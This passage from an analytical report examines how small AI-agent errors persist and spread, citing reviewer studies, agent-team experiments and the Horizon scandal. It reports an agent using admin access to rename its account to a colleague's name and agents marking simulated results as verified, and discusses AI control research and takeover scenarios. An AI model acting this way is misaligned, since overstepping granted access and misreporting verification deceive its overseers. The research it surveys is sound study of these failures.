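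Chen and colleagues tested this on small edits to documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and planted faults such as a deleted citation. They compared contracts with simpler ways of applying an edit, including Git, the standard tool for combining changes to files.

| Method | Edits completed safely | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing exact text, with no other protection | 46 of 180 | 132 |
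| Git merge | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract written by one model | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git handled all 36 cases in which the only difficulty was someone else's change to the document. It could not distinguish changes the user had authorized from those the user had not, so it merged most of the planted faults without reporting a conflict. The second model made some contracts fit the request better but didn't increase the number of completed edits.

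These results are encouraging, but Chen and colleagues chose the faults themselves, and a small edit to a LaTeX file is easier to describe in advance than a reorganization of a ledger. A contract also can't verify that a permitted change is correct. In one run, the agent was supposed to rename a heading but instead changed the same words in a comment that readers never see. The program accepted the edit because it was within the two-line limit.

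At the supplier firm, a contract could have preserved the note about phoning before changing any bank details and stopped a bad command from overwriting 400 payment terms. It would not have stopped the agent from entering the wrong tax code for the bookseller, because filling in that field was part of its job. Firms that adopt such limits should have fewer large losses, and a larger share of their remaining errors will probably be plausible but wrong values in fields the agent was allowed to change.

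## Who catches small errors, and who passes them on?

The harm from a wrong tax code depends on who reads the entry next. That reader may be an accountant, another agent, or the same agent working from its own notes a month later, and any of them can correct the code or use it in later work.

### Why people miss rare errors

People who look for something rare, such as a gun in luggage or a tumor on an X-ray, miss a larger share of targets than people who look for something common. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In the best-known experiment (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched pictures somewhat like those baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

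In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff repeated the test with 20 young adults, who looked for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of the adults could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
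| 2% | 31% | 10% |

People had often seen the tool but had already pressed "no" out of habit. If an "approve" button in review software files the agent's entry at once and brings up the next one, the reviewer, like the group that couldn't correct anything, has no chance to undo a mistaken approval.

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explained missed tumors, because radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. But experts at work also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read during those months showed cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans, half of which showed cancer, in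 a single session and missed 12% of the cancers. The radiologists knew that the later session was a study, so rarity may not explain the whole difference.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before reporting one, but they could tell targets from other things about as well as when targets were common. The effect was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. An accountant who approves an agent's entries rarely gets such feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate the problem in offices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because journals are less likely to publish small studies that find nothing.

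### Trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking other evidence. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students on a simple flight simulator. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges, and press a button to report events. Half had an automatic aid that announced these events. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong advice about another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

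Of the six events that the aid didn't announce, students using it missed 2.44 on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice in 3.92 of six cases, although a look at the gauges would have shown the error. They did so even though they underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling staff that an agent makes mistakes may therefore not be enough to make them check its work.

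People monitor a machine better when they have nothing else to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a similar simulator. After about 20 minutes, those whose automatic monitor had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose monitor alternated between high and low reliability. When watching the monitor was their only task, people detected failures very well whether its reliability was constant or not. An accountant who sets aside an hour to check entries should therefore catch more errors than one who approves them between phone calls.

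In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the machine hadn't flagged. Teaching people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing what the machine had left out. An agent makes this kind of omission when it drops a note from a supplier's entry.

### Doctors who review AI drafts

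Biro and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted replies to patients. Twenty primary care doctors each received 18 patient messages with drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 dealt with the errors inadequately. Three quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

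This was a small simulation, and doctors may take more care with their own patients. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error. If the prevalence effect applies to text as well as pictures, doctors would miss an even larger share of errors when only one in 500 drafts contained one.

Human review did much better with speech recognition. The review article *For the record* reports that checking by a person reduced clinically significant errors in notes made with such software from 63.6% to 7.8%. With errors that common, reviewers would expect to find some. Misheard words are also easier to notice than wrong statements in a fluent AI draft, because a misheard word often makes a sentence look odd.

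Careful review takes time, and clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care staff. The analysis found that AI drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work. If checking a draft takes as long as writing the reply, a busy doctor has a strong incentive to skim it.

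### Can a more accurate agent do more harm?

A more accurate agent makes fewer errors and gives people more reason to trust it, so they will probably miss a larger share of the errors that remain. The harm depends on how many errors people miss, which is the total number of errors multiplied by the share they miss. In the picture and mammogram experiments, the number of missed targets fell a lot as targets became rarer.

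| Experiment | Items with a target | Share missed | Missed per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 50% | 7% | 35 |
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 1% | 30% | 3 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 19 |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 2% | 31% | 6 |
| Evans and colleagues | 50% | 12% | 60 |
| Evans and colleagues | about 1% | 30% | 3 |

When errors become rarer, the total number missed falls unless the share missed rises by at least as large a factor. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, targets became five times as rare and the share missed rose by a factor of 1.6, so the total number missed fell by about two thirds.

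A small improvement in accuracy can let more errors through if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors per 1,000 entries and a reviewer misses 20% of them, so four get through. If a new version makes 10 errors but the reviewer relaxes and misses half, five get through. But if the new version made fewer than four errors per 1,000 entries, fewer would get through than with the old version, even if nobody checked the entries.

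Very rare kinds of error may be an exception. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If two items were equally easy to recognise, one that appeared in exactly 1% of searches would get through 0.8 times per 1,000 searches, and one that appeared in 0.15% would get through 1.1 times, so the rarer item would do slightly more damage. Similarly, a reviewer who corrects wrong tax codes every day could overlook the one changed bank account of the year.

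Skitka's experiment compared students with and without the aid, which is closer to a firm's decision about whether to use an agent. Students with the aid got 88.7 of the 100 events right, and those without it got 83.7. More than half of the aided students' mistakes were on the 12 events where the aid failed. Based on Skitka's averages, they got 94% of events right when the aid was right and 47% when it failed. At those rates, they would have done worse than the unaided students only if the aid had been right less than about 77% of the time.

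So accuracy usually matters more, at least for the number of errors. But firms care about harm, and reviewers may be best at catching the least harmful errors. A less attentive reviewer also lowers the correction rate in the stock model, so each error that gets through lasts longer.

### Agents that ignore the evidence

Agents also pass on errors that they could have noticed. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and waited for an answer for the remaining 81 turns. Two of the screens it saw showed what had gone wrong. The task failed, and the account kept the false name, which left a small error in the chat for the next user to find.

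Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six systems in which several agents worked together, mostly on research questions. In each run, they looked for the earliest mistake that contributed to the final failure. The median position of that mistake was 18% of the way through the run. In 40 runs, an agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information, and in 25, an agent made something up.

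In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), an agent or tool produced evidence against the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually the agent that received it never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

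Noticing a problem didn't save these runs either. A deviation was flagged in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the mistake. The new plan usually changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

These numbers are weaker evidence about agents in general than they seem, because Wang and colleagues studied only failures. Suppose 1,000 runs contain a mistake and evidence against it, and agents use the evidence to rescue 900 of them. In a sample of the 100 that failed, it would look as if agents almost never use evidence. The finding that no response removed the mistake is even less surprising, since a fully repaired mistake couldn't have caused the failure. Agents did repair some other mistakes. In 11 runs, human labelers blamed an earlier step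 than Wang and colleagues did. In most of these, the agent had fixed the earlier error and then failed for another reason.

A language model, Claude, also did all the annotation, and no person has checked a sample of it. In 59% of the runs with human labels, Claude placed the mistake within one step of where people had placed it. The study is most useful as a description of how uncorrected errors spread. They tended to start as a belief in one agent's plan, pass to another agent in a message, and end in an action.

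### Do teams of agents make errors worse?

A team of AI agents can multiply errors if nobody checks each agent's work. The 2025 paper *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* measures this with an error amplification factor, which is the team's error rate divided by a single agent's. A factor above 1 means the team makes errors more often than a single agent does.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) derives an upper limit on the chance of a spoiled result in the simplest case, where n agents each do a separate part of the job and one wrong part spoils the result. If each part is wrong with probability p, the limit is n times p, the same formula as for a report that draws on many records. If a coordinator catches a share d of the wrong parts, the limit falls to n(1 − d) times p. With eight agents and a 1% error rate, about 7.7% of results are spoiled if there are no checks,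 and about 2% if a coordinator catches three quarters of the errors.

The same paper cites measured factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. A coordinator that caught three quarters of the errors would produce about that difference. But a factor of 17.2 can't apply to hard tasks if it compares failure rates. If a single agent fails 10% of the time, the factor can be at most 10, because a team can't fail more than 100% of the time.

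Errors can also spread because agents believe one another. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), a single small planted error led to widespread failure in agent teams. The paper tested six common frameworks for building such teams and identified "consensus inertia" as one of the weaknesses. How far an error spreads depends on how each agent treats the messages it receives. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether individual agents amplified, weakened or corrected errors in their input, and used this to predict how vulnerable whole teams would be. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a method that predicted the results directly. The experiments used small open models on test questions, but a firm could use the same idea to decide where to put a check in a chain of agents.

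Teams can also fail because each agent leaves a problem to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both single agents and teams to write a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. Each team had eight coders and a manager that split the job into eight parts.

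With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 1 to 5 points for two less capable models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team will do on a task from how the model does alone or how a team does on a different task.

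In the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for these three behaviors, the difference shrank to 4 points. Attempted fixes accounted for more than half of the original gap, although this share depends on the order in which the analysis adds the behaviors. This explanation fit the news task less well.

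Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models a little. Teams did best when the manager wrote down the safety requirements for everyone and one coder was responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it. Together, these changes raised the average sepsis score 32 points above the ordinary team's.

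The tasks deliberately put goals in conflict, so a low score may reflect a choice to save money as well as carelessness. All the models were from Anthropic. Still, an office could easily have the same problem if one agent reads invoices, another assigns tax codes and a third pays. Each can do its job as instructed while nobody checks whether the supplier's account makes sense.

### Notes, summaries and invented references

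An agent that keeps notes can pass an error on to itself. In 74 of the 95 failed runs, agents kept a wrong belief or result and used it again. Suppose an agent misreads an invoice and writes in its notes that a printing company is exempt from sales tax. Next month it reads the note instead of the invoice and enters the exemption in the ledger. If it later checks the note against the ledger, the two will match because the ledger entry came from the note.

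Repeated rewriting can lose information even when nobody adds anything false. Suppose an agent summarizes a supplier's history every month from the previous summary, and each version has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail. The detail then has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten rewrites. If the agent worked from the original documents each time, the chance would stay at 95%, because a detail left out of one summary could still appear in the next.

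Invented references can spread in a similar way. Language models sometimes cite a paper that doesn't exist, and anyone who looks for it in a library catalogue or the journal's archive can discover this in a few minutes. But an author who copies the reference without looking creates a second document that cites it. A person or agent who then searches for the title will find two citations, which makes the paper seem more real. Counting citations can't reveal the error, because they all go back to the same mistake.

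### Checks with measured effects

One way to keep reviewers alert is to plant known errors among the items they check. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the pictures. Adding 50 trials with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, helped students find more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Spreading the added trials out worked about as well as putting them in one block. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit was larger for the kind that appeared more often in the added trials.

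Planted tax errors would therefore probably help an accountant find wrong tax codes, but might do little for missing notes. Airports in many countries already project false images of weapons into screeners' X-ray pictures. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve cancer detection compared with having two people read each scan. Becker and colleagues also list several remedies that failed to reduce the prevalence effect, including filming people while they searched and showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at yet. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether having two people search reduces the effect.

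A second reader checking an agent's work needs information that the agent didn't use. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker that read the neglected evidence could have spotted the mistake in 74% of the failed runs. This is an estimate, since they didn't rerun the tasks with such a checker. The reviewers in Srinivasan and colleagues' teams show that just adding a review step can achieve very little.

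Recording provenance, meaning where each stored fact came from, has better experimental support. *From Spark to Fire* added a software layer that traced how claims passed between agents, and this layer kept errors from taking over the final result in at least 89% of runs. Wang and colleagues considered provenance the most direct remedy in 20 of their 95 runs, more than any other control, mainly because a rule against storing facts without a source would have blocked invented facts. At the supplier firm, each bank account number would carry a link to the form it came from. The agent could still misread the form, but a reviewer could spot the error in seconds.

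Comparing a record with an outside source can catch a mistake that all the internal records share. In the sepsis task, this meant running the finished program on real patient data, which single agents did more often than teams. But people can still miss errors even with a good source available. Skitka's students had gauges that were always right, and they still followed the aid's wrong advice about two thirds of the time. A payment system can avoid relying on people to remember the check if it blocks each payment until the account number matches the supplier's signed form.

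Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the mistake was already in the plan or the instructions, so the agent would have repeated it. In current systems, a restored agent can also repeat a payment it has already made.

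## Could accumulated small errors cause a catastrophe?

A duplicate payment costs one firm some money, and a ledger full of wrong entries might at worst bankrupt it. Some people who study AI think small harms from AI could add up to far more than that, even to the collapse of civilisation. The evidence is weaker for the larger harms.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

An existential catastrophe wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Writers who worry that AI could cause one have usually described a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

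Her argument has four steps. AI systems first cause separate, limited disruptions in the economy, politics and the military. These disruptions then spread between the three areas and make one another worse. Society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption does more damage than the last. Finally, a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed brings down several systems at once.

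Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, unemployment and loss of rights. A cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents, markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source riot, and regional conflicts turn into wars. But such a large attack would be a disaster for a healthy society too, so the scenario doesn't show how much of the collapse is due to the earlier decline.

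Toby Ord, who proposed the half-life model of agent failure, defined catastrophe in a way that seems to exclude accumulated small errors. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, he defines it as a single decisive event, not "any combination of events that is bad in sum". Her scenario also ends with a decisive event, so they disagree less than it first appears. The practical difference is when to act, because on her account guarding against the final shock would be too late if the society had already lost its ability to recover.

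The small disruptions in Kasirzadeh's hypothesis are social harms in general, and she doesn't argue that clerical errors in particular could add up to a catastrophe. She does mention that one system's errors can grow as other systems build on them, and in her scenario the crisis makes minor AI errors in healthcare and communications worse. Using her hypothesis to show that errors such as wrong tax codes threaten civilisation would require a further argument.

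Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give an example even less like clerical error. Someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and acceptable, but over many sessions the user finds it harder to consider other explanations. They call this scenario illustrative and say it isn't evidence that every system has this effect. They also cite a four-week experiment in which the type of chatbot and conversation people were assigned had no significant effect on their well-being. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already unhappy.

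They argue mainly that safety assessments neglect harms that depend on a long history of use, because vivid disasters and single bad answers are easier to notice. They also point out that accumulation is "more than a count of small failures", since the order and combination of failures matter. For example, the supplier firm's missing note about phoning before any change of bank details does no harm until a fraudster writes in.

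### Theories of accidents

The psychologist James Reason studied how small failures combine into large ones. He distinguished active failures, such as a pilot pulling the wrong lever, from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that lie dormant in an organisation until something sets them off. In his best-known model, each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up. This is more likely when the safeguards share a weakness, for example if every check on a payment relies on the same faulty supplier file.

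Reason's theory predicts that organisations with more dormant faults will have more accidents. Its critics object that it doesn't explain what the holes are or why they line up. An investigator who looks hard enough will find dormant faults in any organisation, including those that never have an accident.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning each failure sets off the next before anyone can intervene. Adding safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex. Researchers at Berkeley challenged Perrow's theory by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seemed to have both features but few serious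 accidents. Other critics say that nobody can measure complexity or coupling well enough to test the theory.

A firm that pays its invoices every Friday is loosely coupled, since staff have days to stop a wrong payment. It loses that slack if agents read, approve and pay an invoice within a minute. Perrow's theory explains how small errors can cause a disaster, but it requires only a few failures in an unlucky combination and doesn't need many errors to accumulate.

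Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) offers a theory of why people stop reacting to warning signs. It examines NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights. The design didn't allow for such damage, but the shuttle had come back safely each time, so they gradually came to see it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Her theory predicts that people will tolerate more and more errors as long as nothing bad happens, which is a reason for concern about firms whose agents' mistakes have done no harm so far.

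In *Drift into Failure* (2011), Sidney Dekker extended the idea to organisations that move toward disaster in small steps while trying to save time and money. One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 after a poorly greased screw assembly in the tail wore out, killing all 88 people on board. Between 1987 and 1996, the airline lengthened the time between greasings in several steps, from about 500 flight hours to about 2,550. Each step probably looked safe because nothing had gone wrong after the previous one.

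The main criticism of both theories is that they rely on hindsight. Organisations relax rules all the time, often because a rule was too strict, and a manager can't use either theory to predict which change will be fatal. Some critics also think the theories place too little blame on the people in charge.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The Horizon scandal shows how errors in accounting records can ruin thousands of lives. British post office branches have used the Horizon computer system for their accounts since about 1999. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), some employees of Fujitsu, the supplier, discovered before the system went live that bugs could make a branch's accounts show false losses.

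Fraser (2019), the judge in a case that postmasters brought against the Post Office over its Horizon software, listed such faults in *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects*. One of them, the "receipts and payments mismatch" bug, occurred mostly between August and October 2010. Another was discovered in 2015 at a small branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. When the postmistress recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, the screen didn't close as it should have. She pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times, so £24,000 seemed to be missing.

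Fujitsu then looked for similar duplicates and found 112 over five years. The Post Office or the branches had already corrected 108 of them. In the stock model, this bug had a low inflow of errors and a high correction rate, and many companies would have tolerated it.

The Post Office's response to apparent losses was far more harmful. It held postmasters liable for them, and between 2000 and 2013 it prosecuted people in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting using Horizon's data. Postmasters began complaining about false figures almost as soon as the system arrived. The Inquiry found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could produce such errors. The Post Office still maintained that the data was always accurate.

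In its closing statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry in December 2024, the Post Office admitted to a mindset that Horizon had no bugs and that any problems were due to user error or dishonesty. The Legal Action Group, a legal charity, quotes Fraser's description of the Post Office's approach as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". The law made matters worse because courts presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and postmasters rarely had access to such evidence. BCS (2025), the British professional body for computing, has called for a review of that presumption.

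Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands responsible for losses. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry reported that there were about 10,000 eligible claimants by 2025. Some had been held liable for only tens or hundreds of pounds, while others had gone to prison. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* says that more than 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

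Horizon's bugs created false losses, and the Post Office turned them into debts and prison sentences. Even with the same bugs, if the Post Office had investigated complaints honestly, most victims would probably have had some weeks of worry and then a corrected account. If the software had been perfect but the Post Office had behaved the same way, clerks would still have mistyped figures, and it might have treated some of those mistakes as theft. There would have been fewer victims, but probably still some.

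No one can say how many of the losses came from bugs. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions together in 2024, without anyone tracing each loss to a particular fault. The full account of who was responsible has also been slow to arrive. In July 2026, the inquiry's chair wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still months away from finishing the remaining five volumes (Williams, 2026).

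The Horizon bugs were latent conditions in Reason's sense, but Perrow's tight coupling doesn't explain a scandal that unfolded over two decades. The scandal also complicates Orr's view that people keep data accurate by using it. Postmasters used their accounts every day, noticed the errors and reported them, but the Post Office trusted Horizon's records more than the postmasters. A company that assumes its agents' ledgers are right could make the same mistake with a supplier who insists that an invoice is unpaid.

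### Flawed research on AI safety

Small errors could matter most in research on whether an AI system is safe to release. Suppose agents run most of the tests on a new model. One leaves out the runs that crashed, another marks an ambiguous answer as harmless, and a third copies a threshold from an outdated file. People would tolerate any of these mistakes in ordinary work, but together they could produce a convincing report that a dangerous model is safe. The more findings a report relies on, the more likely it is that at least one is flawed. Most such flaws wouldn't change the conclusion, though, and a careful report's conclusion wouldn't depend on any single finding.

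The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a related argument in *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025). He thinks disaster is most likely to come from "slop", AI-written safety research that looks right but isn't, rather than from an AI that deliberately deceives people. In his version, the danger comes mainly from how hard the research is to check. A plausible but fundamentally wrong theory of how to control a superintelligent system would be one large error, even if it looked no worse than the rest of the work.

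The closest evidence comes from ordinary research. In Epoch AI's test, GPT-6 Astra's own low token budget caused missing answers, which it mistook for a finding about the models' abilities. The same slip in a safety test could make a model look harmless, because a run that returns no answer can't return a harmful one. The agent teams in the sepsis experiment often failed to test their finished program on real data, which would be just as serious in safety work. But there is no well-known case of a company releasing a dangerous model because of accumulated slips in AI-written research.

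Companies can also check this kind of research in ways that weren't practical before. Agents can easily rerun an experiment from the raw data. A company could also plant a model with a known dangerous behavior among the models under test and see whether the research process finds it. Neither check would reliably catch a blind spot that all the agents share.

This route would end in catastrophe only if the released model did something sudden and irreversible, because a gradual failure would give the company time to notice its mistake and withdraw the model. In that case, the accumulated small errors would lead to a decisive event of the kind Ord describes.

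### The "hot mess" argument

A model can fail at a task in the same way every time or in a different way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which kind of failure dominates. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer. Variance is the inconsistent part. The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of the total error.

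For example, suppose a model writes a program 100 times, and the program passes a test 90 times. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.9. The bias is 0.1, so bias² is 0.01, and the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Error-incoherence is therefore 0.09 / 0.10, or 90%. If the program passes only 10 times, bias² is 0.81 and the variance is still 0.09, so error-incoherence falls to 10%. On a single pass/fail test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a high value can mean that the model rarely fails.

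Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all old by now, on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that were inconsistent. This was also true when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent.

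The researchers concluded that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failure will more often resemble an industrial accident than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their blog post gives the hypothetical example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, pointed out that a model with very small errors can still count as highly incoherent under the paper's measure, so the measure is little evidence of whether a superintelligent system would pursue a goal effectively. He also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the result about reasoning length may come from the questions, since a long chain of reasoning can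 justify more answers than a short one.

Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, admitted that parts of the blog post were sloppy, and the team revised it. He defended the paper, saying that the link between longer tasks and inconsistent errors was extremely robust. He argued that AI companies work hard to reduce total errors, but not to change the mix of consistent and inconsistent ones. He also said that larger or more intelligent systems were less consistent in two of three settings. However, one of those two was a survey of people's opinions, and the other used small models trained on an artificial task.

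The finding about length is fairly convincing for those models, but its implications for records are mixed. Inconsistent errors partly cancel out in totals, but they are harder to trace than errors from a single wrong rule. Averaging several answers reduces variance in proportion to their number, though Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for irreversible actions, such as sending a payment. Their experiments compared repeated attempts at the same task and did not test how errors build up from one task to the next.

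*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to the argument that Kasirzadeh leaves out. Its author worries that badly made agents will cause everyone constant minor trouble until society can no longer solve its problems. A household might spend each week disputing a wrong bill, a lost appointment and a cancelled insurance policy. The hypothesis is coherent, but the author offers it casually, with little evidence beyond some outages at Amazon's cloud service.

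### Why small errors might stay small

One objection is that slow harm gives people time to correct it. Past societies have usually survived a lot of bad record-keeping, and humanity has survived even the collapse of civilisations. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience.

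The Horizon case shows the limits of this objection inside an institution, because time helps only if the people who see an error can do something about it. Postmasters noticed the errors early and had many years to get them corrected, but they had no power to make the Post Office listen.

Another objection is that local errors stay local. The bookseller's wrong tax code affects the bookseller, its customer and perhaps a tax office, and it has no connection to another firm's mistakes. Shared software weakens this objection. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. If thousands of firms use the same agent, a bad update could likewise spoil all their records within a day. But that would be a sudden large failure that everyone would know about. Small errors would have to go unnoticed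 in many firms at once to do comparable damage.

Rare extreme events may account for most of the expected loss, and this is the objection that matters most for deciding what to guard against. Suppose agents make a million small errors a year at $10 each, and there is also a one in 1,000 chance each year of a single failure that costs $100 billion. The small errors cost $10 million a year. The rare failure costs $100 million a year on average, although there is a 98% chance that it won't happen in 20 years. A company that looked only at its past losses would probably conclude that small errors were the only problem.

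However, small errors may also make the rare failure more likely, as Reason's theory suggests. If outdated contact lists and wrong maintenance records raised its chance from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, they would add $100 million a year to the expected loss, again ten times their direct cost. Nobody has measured this effect for AI agents, and it could be close to zero. But because it is possible, the importance of extreme events isn't in itself a reason to ignore small errors.

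### Which links have evidence?

There is good evidence that small errors can stay in records for years and spread to other records. There is also strong evidence that an institution can trust bad records so much that it harms thousands of people, but this evidence comes largely from cases like Horizon, which became famous because they went so wrong. Nobody has counted the accounting systems whose owners found similar bugs and fixed them, so Horizon shows that such a disaster is possible but not how likely it is.

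The evidence that errors slow their own correction is weaker. It comes mostly from simulations such as Rudolph and Repenning's, and nobody seems to have observed the effect in records that AI agents maintain. There is no direct evidence that clerical errors by AI agents are weakening society as a whole, or that a society weakened in this way could not recover. An existential catastrophe from accumulated clerical errors is therefore speculative, and the more plausible scenarios depend on a separate decisive event, such as the release of a dangerous model.

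A disaster on the scale of Horizon is much easier to imagine. If agents maintained a benefits agency's records on ten million people and got only one in 1,000 seriously wrong, that would affect 10,000 people, about the number of Horizon claimants. The harm to them would depend mostly on whether the agency stopped their payments automatically and whether anyone there had the authority to accept their word over the record.

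## Should accumulated small errors count as a separate category of harm?

If a benefits agency's AI agents got 10,000 people's payments slightly wrong, staff might handle each case as a separate complaint, and nobody would have to record the 10,000 as one problem. A separate category of harm would give people a reason to add such cases up, but somebody would have to define it, collect figures for it and settle the borderline cases.

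### What would justify a category?

The case for a separate category would be good if accumulated small errors had their own cause, needed their own detection method or remedy, or fell outside existing categories.

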